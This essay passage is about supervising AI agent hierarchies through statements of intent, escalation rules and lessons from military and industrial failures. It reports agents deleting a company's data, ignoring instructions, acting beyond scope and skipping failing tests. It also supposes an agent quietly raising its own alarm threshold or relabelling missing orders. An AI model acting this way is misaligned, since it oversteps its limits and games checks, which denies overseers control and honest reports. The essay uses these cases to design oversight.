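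For everything else, the supervisor does better to review the lead agents' plans than the workers' commands. But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agents will follow it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. At PocketOS, a plan to fix mismatched credentials in staging would have looked harmless, and it probably wouldn't have included the deletion. The automatic check therefore has to compare each action with the approved plan and send the supervisor any irreversible step that the plan didn't include.

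## What must a statement of intent contain?

An automatic check can compare a worker's actions with an approved plan, but this only helps while the plan still fits the situation. When something unplanned happens, the worker has to decide what to do based on what it knows about the purpose of the job. Armies have dealt with this problem for two centuries, and mission command is their best-known answer.

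### From Prussia to current doctrine

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better to threats and opportunities if they could act on what they saw. The US Department of the Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces mission command to these reforms. The German army wrote the approach into its drill regulations in 1888, after decades of argument, and German military writers soon called it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

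Historians disagree about how consistently German officers practised mission command. A German training document from 1944 put deviations from orders at about 5%, which suggests that subordinates mostly followed their orders.

The American manual gives an example from the Civil War. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that all the Union armies would attack together that spring. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left him "free to execute it" in his own way but asked to see his plan early. Sherman replied within a week with a plan and a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies, which showed that he understood why Grant wanted the attack.

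British doctrine follows the same pattern. NATO's main doctrine publication, which Britain issues with its own additions, makes a subordinate's freedom depend on the commander's trust. It also requires commanders and subordinates to understand each other, so commanders have to know what constraints their subordinates face.

### What the superior states

In the American manual, a commander's intent can include three parts. The purpose is the reason for the operation beyond the unit's own task. Key tasks are the things the force as a whole must do, whichever unit does them. The end state is the conditions that should exist when the operation ends. These parts set the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative. The rest of the order assigns tasks and resources and covers essential coordination, but leaves out how to do each task.

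Commanders write the intent themselves, and keep it to a short paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. The British field marshal William Slim let his staff write his operation orders throughout the Second World War, but always wrote the paragraph on intention himself.

An AI worker can reread its instructions, so memory matters less. Brevity is still useful because the orchestrating agent and the lead agents can then copy the whole statement, word for word, into every task they hand down. (If they paraphrase it, the meaning may shift at each level.)

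A statement with several aims also has to rank them. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* gives the example "Take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers". A subordinate who can't do both can't tell which aim to give up. The shop's supervisor would make the same mistake by asking for a fast and safe move without saying which matters more.

The Department of the Army lists risk, training, trust and the need for close timing among the things to consider when deciding how much freedom to give subordinates. In an air assault, the flight and landing need more precise coordination than the manoeuvre on the ground. In the shop, the switch to the new database also needs precise coordination, so the lead agents should follow a fixed sequence for it, even if they decide for themselves how to copy the records.

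### When the order no longer fits

Under mission command, subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. They must then adapt, and report to the commander when they can. If there is time, they should describe the new situation and recommend a course of action before departing from the order. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must act. Under the manual, they should also act when in doubt, provided the action stays within the commander's intent.

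Ordinarily, subordinates report what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it. Automation researchers call this management by exception, and as in automation, the commander may read the message too late. Commanders remain responsible for whatever their subordinates do, and according to the manual, they should keep checking.

A rule that favours action makes sense in battle, where waiting can get people killed or let the enemy escape. The shop's workers rarely lose much by waiting, and some of their mistakes can't be undone. The supervisor should therefore give them a different written rule. When in doubt, they should carry on with any work the problem doesn't affect, do nothing the shop can't undo, and ask what to do.

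### What the commander must hear about

Subordinates who may act alone also need to know what information the commander must have. American commanders list this before an operation as "commander's critical information requirements". The items cover the enemy, the surroundings and the commander's own forces. CIMSEC's *The Currency of Mission Command* stresses that each item ties a piece of information to a decision. The website Armchair General recommends writing the items in if-then form, in words plain enough that whoever sees the event can recognise it without further analysis.

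*Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), from the US Joint Staff's directorate for joint training (J7), warns commanders against keeping an item on their own list of requirements after delegating the decision it supports, because this slows subordinates down and adds reports that nobody above them needs. It also distinguishes critical information from "wake-up criteria", events that the commander must hear about quickly even if they call for no decision. In one example list, the death of a coalition soldier is in the most urgent category, and a command post's loss of communications for more than two hours is in the next. Staff should know whom to tell, how soon, and whether an email is enough.

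The shop's list might look like this:

| If | Then the supervisor must decide | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| The order totals in the two databases differ by more than ten | Whether to pause the copying | Alert at once |
| A rehearsal of the switch back to the old database fails | Whether to cancel the move | Alert at once |
| The copying falls more than a day behind | Whether to postpone the switch | Next scheduled report |

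Each row lists an exception trigger and its threshold, and the last column connects the trigger to the reporting interval. The supervisor can derive the rows from the statement of intent by asking what would endanger each part of the end state.

No list of a commander's information requirements covers everything. Honorato and McConnell, in *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments*, discuss what the US Army calls "exceptional information", which would have answered one of the commander's requirements if somebody had thought to write that requirement down. In 1862, Union soldiers found a copy of Robert E. Lee's orders, which revealed where his army was going. No staff officer would have put that on a list beforehand. Honorato and McConnell blame the Union general George McClellan for failing to recognise how urgent it was.

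A subordinate can recognise such information only by knowing what the commander is trying to do. A worker in the shop should therefore escalate anything on the list, and anything else the supervisor would have put there had they thought of it. The worker can identify those unlisted items only if it has a good statement of intent.

### Do subordinates decide as the commander intended?

Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested this with four US Army battalions in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*. According to Shattuck's *An Empirical Study of Commander's Intent*, each battalion commander had a week to turn a brigade order into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

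The researchers then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy blocked the companies from completing their mission, but the companies could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described how the company commanders should respond. The company commanders, who had not heard this description, thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether their decisions matched it.

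Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, which gave 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53%) as matching their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and chosen the right action by luck. Three others differed substantially from the battalion commander's own decision, but the battalion commander accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, only 11 decisions matched (34%).

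The stricter figure may be too harsh, since a different decision can still serve the same purpose. The sample is also small, with 32 decisions and only four battalion commanders. Even if the decisions were independent, the true rate behind the 53% could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 69%. Still, these were professional officers with explicit statements of intent, and the researchers had made sure that the statements contained enough information to handle the surprises.

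Subordinates who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They then referred to the order and the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't mention the statement. Some misjudged times and distances or overlooked information they had received. A few refused to act until they knew more, and some stuck to their assigned mission even though events elsewhere threatened the battalion's larger aim. In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant.

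All sixteen had briefed their plans to the battalion commander, and many still decided differently when the plan broke down. Approving an orchestrating agent's plan therefore does not confirm that the agent understands the purpose. A supervisor would learn more by asking what the agent would do if a particular part of the plan failed.

The match rate also affects how much a worker should decide alone. If a worker decides as intended in a share m of doubtful cases, a wrong decision costs X, asking costs A and the supervisor's answer is always right, the escalation rule becomes

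(1 − m)X > A.

If asking costs $10, a worker that matches the supervisor's intent 53% of the time should settle a case alone only if a wrong decision would cost less than about $21. At 90%, the limit rises to $100. An officer in battle may lose a great deal by asking, because the opportunity will be gone before the answer arrives, and that can justify acting alone even at a poor match rate.

### When agents do what nobody wanted

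AI agents also depart from what people intended, often while completing the task. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected, and excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability. For example, one user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

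The researchers defined 23 categories of failure, and a language model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts and assigned each to a category. Several bear directly on a statement of intent:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course of work | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
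| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Better wording might have prevented many of the failures in the last three rows, because the agent misjudged how much freedom it had. It would have helped less with those in the first row, because the users had already said what they wanted. An important limit therefore also needs a permission or an automatic check to enforce it.

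These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the reports over the eighteen months, possibly because models now follow instructions better. But complaints about wasted time and computing rose, which alone would shrink the share of everything else.

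Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each judged five kinds of failure from written scenarios. The kinds they considered most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). One of these was taking a consequential step without asking. Only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific delegation failure from memory, although scenarios later reminded users of many more. A supervisor may therefore have had several misunderstandings without being able to recall any.

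Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy that users described after a failure, at 36% of the remedies. When an agent had overstepped its authority, users relied on permissions.

### What happens when instructions leave something out

Experiments can measure how much an omission harms an agent's work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks that agents could do and removed four kinds of information: goals (what to produce), constraints (limits or methods), inputs (which file or system to use) and context (background knowledge, such as which team "the team" was). In some runs, the agent could ask a simulated user who had the missing information.

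The table shows results on tasks that required agents to use various software tools. Each figure is the percentage of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instructions | One piece missing | One missing, can ask | Two missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 74 | 39 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50 | 71 | 44 | 73 |
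| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 45 | 68 | 40 | 77 |

Agents did worse when they could not ask questions, partly because the researchers chose half of these task versions after agents had consistently failed them without the missing information. The more telling result is that agents still failed about a fifth to a third of the tasks when they could ask someone who knew the answer. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions.

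Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can do more harm than leaving something out. Phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to confidently make wrong assumptions, whereas an obvious gap could prompt them to ask. If the supervisor hasn't decided something, it is probably safer to write "not decided, ask me" than "use a sensible format".

Some gaps appear only once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, which they may discover only partway through. The agents rarely asked for help at the right time. The researchers trained a mid-sized model with a score that rewards finding real gaps and penalises needless questions. It learned to ask more appropriately, so this kind of judgment can improve with training.

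Users also rarely list the actions an agent must not take, so the agent has to infer them, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026). The paper's test instructions leave out the permitted scope so that agents have to work out the boundary instead of matching their actions against the text. A supervisor, however, wants agents to be able to check their actions against the text. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) notes that instructions for running live systems often fail to specify the operation, the object or the scope. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data guessed wrongly about the object, since it thought the volume belonged only to the test environment.

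A statement for AI agents should therefore contain everything an officer would write, plus some things an officer could take for granted. It should name the exact systems involved, define terms that agents could read in two ways, and list prohibited actions.

### A bad and a good statement for the shop

Here is a statement that a busy supervisor might write:

> Move all orders to the new database by Friday. Work quickly but carefully, keep the data clean and don't disrupt customers. Use your judgment and tell me about anything important.

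The statement gives no reason for the move and doesn't specify whether speed or care matters more. The agents have to guess what "clean" and "important" mean, and the statement doesn't prohibit anything.

A better one might read:

> **Purpose.** The old database is slow and hard to repair. The refunds desk and the accountants must be able to rely on the new one. The refunds desk looks up orders by the number on the customer's receipt. **Key tasks.** Copy the orders, keep the shop open, compare the copy with the original, and rehearse switching back. **End state.** The shop runs on the new database. Staff can find every paid order by its receipt number, with the right customer, date and amount. **Limits.** Change nothing in the old database. Only the fourth team may redirect live orders. **Priorities.** Losing no orders comes first, staying open second, and finishing by Friday third. **If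 the plan doesn't fit.** Carry on with unaffected work, do nothing we can't undo, and report the problem with a suggested solution.

The supervisor would attach the exact names of both databases, a definition of "paid order" and the list of events to report.

Now suppose the shop bought a smaller competitor years ago and nobody remembers that the competitor used the same order numbers. A worker finds 1,800 old orders whose numbers already belong to other customers' orders. The new database rejects them because it allows each number only once.

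Under the first statement, giving the 1,800 orders new numbers looks like a sensible way to keep the data clean. The copying continues, and the order totals in the two databases agree, so no trigger fires. The worker reports that it has resolved some numbering conflicts, and the lead agent reports that its team has copied all the orders. A month after the switch, a customer brings in an old receipt. The clerk types in the number and gets another customer's order. If 5% of the 1,800 customers contact the shop and each mix-up takes 20 minutes to sort out, the staff lose 30 hours, and they may also refund some of the wrong people.

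Under the second statement, the worker can see that new numbers would defeat the purpose, because the refunds desk searches by receipt number. It can't reach the stated end state with the current database, so it puts the 1,800 orders in a separate table with their original numbers, keeps copying the rest and escalates. It suggests adding a shop code to each order and having the search screen show both orders when two share a number, which the supervisor approves in ten minutes.

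The sentence about receipts matters most, because a statement that only required every paid order to be readable in the new database would have allowed the new numbers. To write that sentence, the supervisor needed to know how the refunds desk works, but didn't need to foresee the duplicate numbers. Writing a statement of intent therefore includes asking the people who will use the result how they use it.

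Even with a good statement, the worker could fail to connect the new numbers with the refunds desk, much as some company commanders never referred to their commander's intent. But the second end state also lets the third team check the result by searching for a sample of receipt numbers and seeing whether the right customer comes up.

### Can mission command work without shared training?

Mission command involves much more than a written statement. Officers share years of training and a professional vocabulary, and the Department of the Army says that trust grows over time through shared experience. Subordinates also answer to their commanders for how they use their authority. An AI agent has no career to lose, and it may start each job with no memory of the last one. On this view, giving agents a commander's intent copies the written part of mission command but leaves out the shared experience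 and accountability that make it work.

The objection is right about the freedom officers have. American doctrine supports tighter control where trust and training are low or the risk is high, so it gives no reason to let a new, untested agent act whenever it is in doubt. But a supervisor can use a statement of intent without granting that freedom. In the shop, the statement helped the worker recognise that it had a problem, and the supervisor still made the decision.

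Shared training also achieves less than the objection assumes. The officers in Shattuck and Woods's study had shared training, and they matched their commanders' intent about half the time at best. Shattuck found no sign that officers who had served longer under their battalion commander did better, although their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. With sixteen officers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it can't show how people without military training would have done. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reports that the army has struggled to practise mission command outside tactical settings, partly because of bureaucracy.

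Accountability is harder to replace. Under American doctrine, a commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility, and the shop's supervisor can do the same. But responsibility also makes officers careful, and a supervisor can't assume it has this effect on an agent. The supervisor has to rely on permissions, holds on deletions and independent checks instead.

The supervisor can also test agents far more easily than an army can test officers. Shattuck's *A Method for Conducting Unit Intent Training* turns the simulation from the study into a low-cost exercise for units. The shop's supervisor could invent 40 surprises, write down the right response to each, and compare the agents' answers with those responses. At three minutes each, writing the responses would take two hours. If the agents matched 36 of the 40, their true match rate on similar surprises would probably be between 77%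 and 96%. Workers that run on the same model with the same instructions should behave alike, so one set of tests gives some evidence about all twenty. The supervisor would have to repeat the tests after a change of model.

However, describing a surprise to an agent doesn't test whether the agent would notice it in real work. The supervisor should therefore also hide a few surprises, such as two orders with the same number, in a test copy of the database. If the workers reliably notice a certain kind of problem and handle it as intended, the supervisor can let them settle that kind alone, starting with decisions that the shop can easily reverse.

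## How have management by exception and mission command failed?

Tests with invented surprises can show how an agent would handle a problem, but not what happens to a whole hierarchy when reports stop arriving or everyone has grown used to a warning. Historians and official investigators have closely studied disasters of this kind in armies, at NASA and at a Welsh oil refinery.

### The Marne, 1914

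At the start of September 1914, Germany seemed close to defeating France. Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) puts the leading troops of the German First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, 30 kilometres from Paris. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, was directing the campaign from Luxembourg, more than 200 kilometres from Kluck's headquarters.

Moltke gave his army commanders wide freedom and relied on them to report and to coordinate with their neighbours. Kluck understood that the aim was to drive the French armies away from Paris and destroy them. Moltke had ordered him to stay behind the Second Army and protect its flank, but Kluck thought he could serve the aim better by pressing ahead. Then a new French army attacked him from the direction of Paris. Kluck turned to face it, which opened a gap of about 50 kilometres between his army and the Second. British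 and French troops advanced into the gap.

Moltke needed to hear about such a gap at once. But by 8 September, according to Strange History (2014), he had been out of touch with both armies for two days. He stayed in Luxembourg and sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the head of an intelligence department, by car. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* notes that Hentsch had only an ambiguous spoken order.

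Hentsch took about a day to reach the First Army. WW2 Weapons' *Diary September 9, 1914* puts his arrival shortly before noon, while Kluck's troops were still attacking. He told the army's headquarters that the Second Army was falling back, that the First risked encirclement, and that both had to retreat. Both armies retreated, and Germany lost its chance of a quick victory.

Germans argued for years about who was to blame. One school of officers and writers held that Hentsch had thrown away a victory, and Magistoria notes that the official history devotes about fifty pages to his mission. Many people instead blamed Kluck, who insisted in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* (von Kluck, 1920) that the central command had imposed the retreat. An army inquiry cleared Hentsch in 1917, but there is no written order, so historians still can't be sure what Moltke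 had authorised. Some think the gap had made a retreat unavoidable.

If they are right, clearer powers for Hentsch would have changed little by 9 September. Requiring both armies to tell Moltke as soon as they began to lose contact with each other might have changed more, because he might have had a few days to close the gap. He would also have needed to be nearer the armies, because radio messages often took many hours to reach him. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, by contrast, spent much of the campaign driving between his generals' headquarters.

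Nobody closer to the front could coordinate the two armies, either. A *Timeline* of the campaign's command failures records that Moltke put the First Army under the Second Army's commander on the first day of mobilisation. But he ended this arrangement in late August, and after that only Moltke could settle a disagreement between the armies.

### Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had the opposite problem, because radios and helicopters let them reach almost any unit at any time. In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld describes a company commander on the ground with the battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above him, and sometimes the division commander higher still. Any of them could ask the company commander for information or step in.

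To use invented figures, if four superiors each ask for an update every ten minutes and each answer takes a minute, the company commander spends 24 minutes of every hour answering them, which is more than an officer can spare in a firefight.

During the Vietnam War, American superiors intervened in almost any fight, however small. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers even chose individual bombing targets in North Vietnam at their Tuesday lunches. Scheduled reports were also plentiful. From 1967, for example, American advisers graded about 12,000 hamlets every month on 18 indicators of security and development.

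Van Creveld argues that the more headquarters tried to decide, the more information they needed, until they struggled to process it. They counted enemy dead and graded hamlets, but these measures were a poor guide to whether they were winning, and the scale of the Tet Offensive in January 1968 still surprised them. The measures also affected how subordinates understood the purpose of their work, since a unit judged by enemy dead has a reason to pursue or exaggerate that number.

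Others explain the failure differently. HistoryNet attributes the dysfunctional chain of command to a decline in integrity, discipline and objectivity among the generals. DiNardo and Hughes, in *Some Cautionary Thoughts on Information Warfare*, argue that an earlier fascination with nuclear weapons left the American forces poorly prepared for a limited, unconventional war. If either explanation is right, reducing the number of reports would not have won the war.

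A narrower, more defensible claim is that company commanders would have had more time to fight if questions had come only from their immediate superior, and only when the answer might change a decision. The trouble came from several levels of command supervising the same fight. The helicopters themselves were often useful, because an officer overhead could see more of the ground, direct artillery and send for help.

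### The Challenger launch, 1986

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second meant as a backup. Rubber responds more slowly in the cold.

Before each shuttle launch, NASA held reviews at four levels. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, certified that they were ready. Project managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama reviewed them next, followed by the shuttle programme's manager in Houston and finally NASA headquarters. Unsolved problems were supposed to move up the levels. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how damage to the boosters' O-rings gradually stopped counting as a problem that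 could halt a launch.

The engineers had originally expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. The standard then changed as follows:

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | The headquarters review for the next flight didn't mention it |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary O-rings in two joints | NASA accepted erosion, which analysis put at 0.090 inches at most, because a test ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed |
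| January 1985 | Gas got past primary O-rings after the coldest launch so far | NASA called the risk acceptable, partly because of the backup ring |
| April 1985 | A primary O-ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded the backup too | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

The margin accepted in 1984 was only about 5%. A year later, the erosion in one joint was almost twice the supposed maximum. NASA attributed this to a faulty leak test on that type of joint and kept flying. It also kept relying on the backup rings, although in December 1982 it had officially stopped counting them as dependable.

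One of NASA's precautions made the O-ring damage more common. Technicians blew air into the joints before launch to check that the O-rings sealed. Higher air pressure made the test more reliable but blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with O-ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

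Some engineers were increasingly alarmed. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers that if the same failure happened in another type of joint, whether that joint held would be a "jump ball." In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" But in December, another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked for the O-ring problems to be closed in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed them. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system marked the problems closed five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, later called this an error.

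### The night before the launch

The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. On the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. Managers at Marshall challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The O-rings were at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off.

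The people arguing about temperature had looked only at flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern. The commission also included the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The same data had been available to NASA and Thiokol before the launch.

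Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle projects manager, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take Thiokol's objections to the next level. The programme manager, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters all testified that they had not known of them. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known, though it was easy to be sure of that after the accident. The Commission also found that no one had invited a safety representative to the discussion with Thiokol.

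### Was it recklessness or routine?

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the original records, disagrees. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, argues that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. The engineers who objected on the last night had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings. Some engineers supported the launch, but the commission called only opponents to testify. All but two agreed that the case against launching was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply to Feynman that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'".

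Vaughan calls this process "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from the expected design as normal. She describes three kinds of warning that are easy to dismiss. A mixed signal is damage followed by several good flights, which suggest the problem is gone. A weak signal is one that seems unlikely to recur, like the unusual cold of January 1985. A routine signal appears so often that people take it as evidence that they understand the machine. By mid-1985, erosion was occurring on every flight, and engineers saw it as an expected side effect of the leak test.

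NASA's staff also had to produce rigorous engineering, keep to the schedule that helped secure money from Congress, and follow a growing number of rules, all at the same time. According to Vaughan, an engineer needed numbers, not just an intuition, to stop a launch. But as long as the existing numbers seemed to show that flying was safe, nobody could interrupt the schedule for tests that might show otherwise.

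The commission criticised Marshall for keeping problems to itself, whereas Vaughan found that managers had obeyed every launch rule. Testimony from the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, largely explains this apparent disagreement. The rules required Marshall to report critical problems, and Aldrich concluded that its managers hadn't considered this one critical. The people who had already accepted the damage therefore also decided whether anyone above them heard about it.

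Sending more information upward might not have been enough. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a briefing that covered every earlier case of O-ring erosion. The commission thought it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the briefing concluded that flying was safe, and the flights continued. This supports Vaughan's argument about "structural secrecy" in *System Effects*, which is that senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their analysis, so the reviews confirmed the teams' judgment instead of testing it.

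Vaughan found the same pattern in the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, which followed years of NASA accepting damage from falling foam. The official board that investigated the accident agreed, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the board's report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

Two rules would probably have made a difference. If every waiver of a launch constraint had required approval from headquarters, senior managers would have had to consider the O-rings before each of the last six launches before *Challenger*. And if any contractor's recommendation not to launch had automatically gone to the launch director, Reinartz could not have stopped the recommendation at his level. The second rule would have been simpler and might have been enough that night, but only the first would have dealt with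 the habit of accepting O-ring damage that had made Marshall's managers so hard to persuade.

### How a threshold drifts

Thresholds can drift without anyone deciding to abandon them, because people judge each new case against the last one they accepted. Vaughan thinks the crucial decision is the first one, when people expect no damage, find some and accept it.

In the shop, the third team escalates when the totals in the two databases differ by more than ten orders. One day they differ by twelve, and the lead agent finds that the missing orders arrived during the count. It raises the limit by a quarter to avoid more false alarms. If it does this after every harmless breach, the limit reaches 93 after ten changes. Each change looks reasonable, but the supervisor would never have agreed to a limit of 93 orders.

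Success makes the new limits seem safer than they are. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*. But if each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 straight successes would still have been 38%. With a 12% risk, it would have been about one in twenty. So no one could tell from the record whether the shuttle was safe or very dangerous, and none of those launches had taken place near 31°F.

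Some changes to a threshold are justified. If the count really includes orders in transit, the shop should raise the limit or, better, correct the count. But it is dangerous to let the agent that would have to stop work decide that it needn't. The supervisor should keep each threshold where the agents can't change it, and require any waiver to state the original limit as well as the current one. Otherwise, a supervisor asked to raise a limit from 75 to 93 may think the change is small, without realizing that the limit was originally 10.

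Thresholds can also drift when someone redefines what to count. Aldrich found that Marshall had stopped classing erosion as an "anomaly", so erosion produced no anomaly reports. A lead agent could likewise reclassify missing orders as "pending", and the count of missing orders would fall to zero.

### The Milford Haven refinery, 1994

On 24 July 1994, lightning upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The two operators in the control room had received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they divided the alarms perfectly, each had less than five seconds to read one, understand it and respond. (The rate was about 25 times what the industry now defines as an alarm flood.)

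A valve central to the accident was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but couldn't get out. It eventually overfilled part of the system that burns off waste gas, and a pipe broke.

The operators had plenty of information, but not in a form that helped them find the fault. Most of the alarms were high priority, so they couldn't use priority to decide what to deal with first. The control screens gave no overview of the process. A display that compared how much liquid was entering and leaving each vessel could have revealed the blockage even though the valve's signal was wrong. The shop's count of orders in both databases is a similar check, because it doesn't rely on a worker's report that it has copied everything.

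Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Running it safely required them to diagnose the fault. A firm threshold for shutting down would have worked well here because operators could tell that they had lost track of the plant's condition without a diagnosis. A rule to shut down if alarms kept arriving faster than operators could read them might have prevented the explosion, although shutting down a refinery has its own risks.

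Besides the alarms, HSE blamed poor maintenance and a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed. With fewer alarms, the operators would still have faced a stuck valve and a misleading signal, but would have had a better chance of working out what was wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. The Patriot's software tracked objects in the air, classified them and recommended or carried out attacks, while its crew monitored the process and could intervene.

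The battery's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery requested an electronic identification signal and got no reply. The crew thought they were under attack and had at most about a minute to decide, so they fired. The British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. The battery also had poor communications with its headquarters, which might have had more information. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

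In the second case, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

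With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate can be dangerous. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one mission in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missile classifications alongside the nine real missiles. Nearly a third of the apparent missiles would then have been friendly aircraft, and a crew that saw only the classification could not have told which ones.

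Investigators and researchers emphasise different remedies. The Defense Science Board found that identification signals were unreliable, air-defence units shared information poorly, and the system was too automated. It recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a person in charge of an automated weapon doesn't ensure effective control, because the crew also needs the expertise to recognise when the machine is wrong, which routine drills don't provide.

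Both are probably right, since an expert crew can't correct a mistake without information from another source, and better information doesn't help a crew that has learned to accept the machine's answer. More time would also have helped, but if the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. A safer rule might have let the battery fire automatically only during a confirmed missile attack, and otherwise required a second source of identification.

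### Five failures and their equivalents for AI agents

Each case corresponds to something that could go wrong during the shop's database move:

| Failure | Case | What it might look like in the shop | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The Marne | Two teams work from different versions of the order list, and neither lead agent reports it | Make any mismatch between teams an exception |
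| Over-control | Vietnam | The supervisor, the orchestrating agent and a lead agent all give instructions to the same worker | Let one level instruct the worker and the others read its log |
| Drifting threshold | *Challenger* | A lead agent keeps raising the limit on missing orders | Send every waiver to the supervisor |
| Overload | Milford Haven | Hundreds of alerts arrive during the switch to the new database | Switch back automatically if the alerts exceed a set rate |
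| A veto without time | Patriot | A worker gives 30 seconds' notice before deleting a table | Require approval, or delay the deletion |

Some of these remedies conflict. Moltke would have needed more reports, while Milford Haven's operators would have needed fewer. A supervisor who responds to a missed warning by adding ten new alerts may fix the lack of reporting but create more alerts than they can handle.

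The cases are also a seriously biased sample, since historians and investigators study them because they ended badly. German commanders had often used their freedom successfully, and NASA's reviews had preceded 24 flights without a fatal accident. The five disasters can show how a setting fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Hindsight also makes the decisive warning look clearer than it did at the time, when it was one of many. This is one of Vaughan's main complaints about the *Challenger* inquiry.

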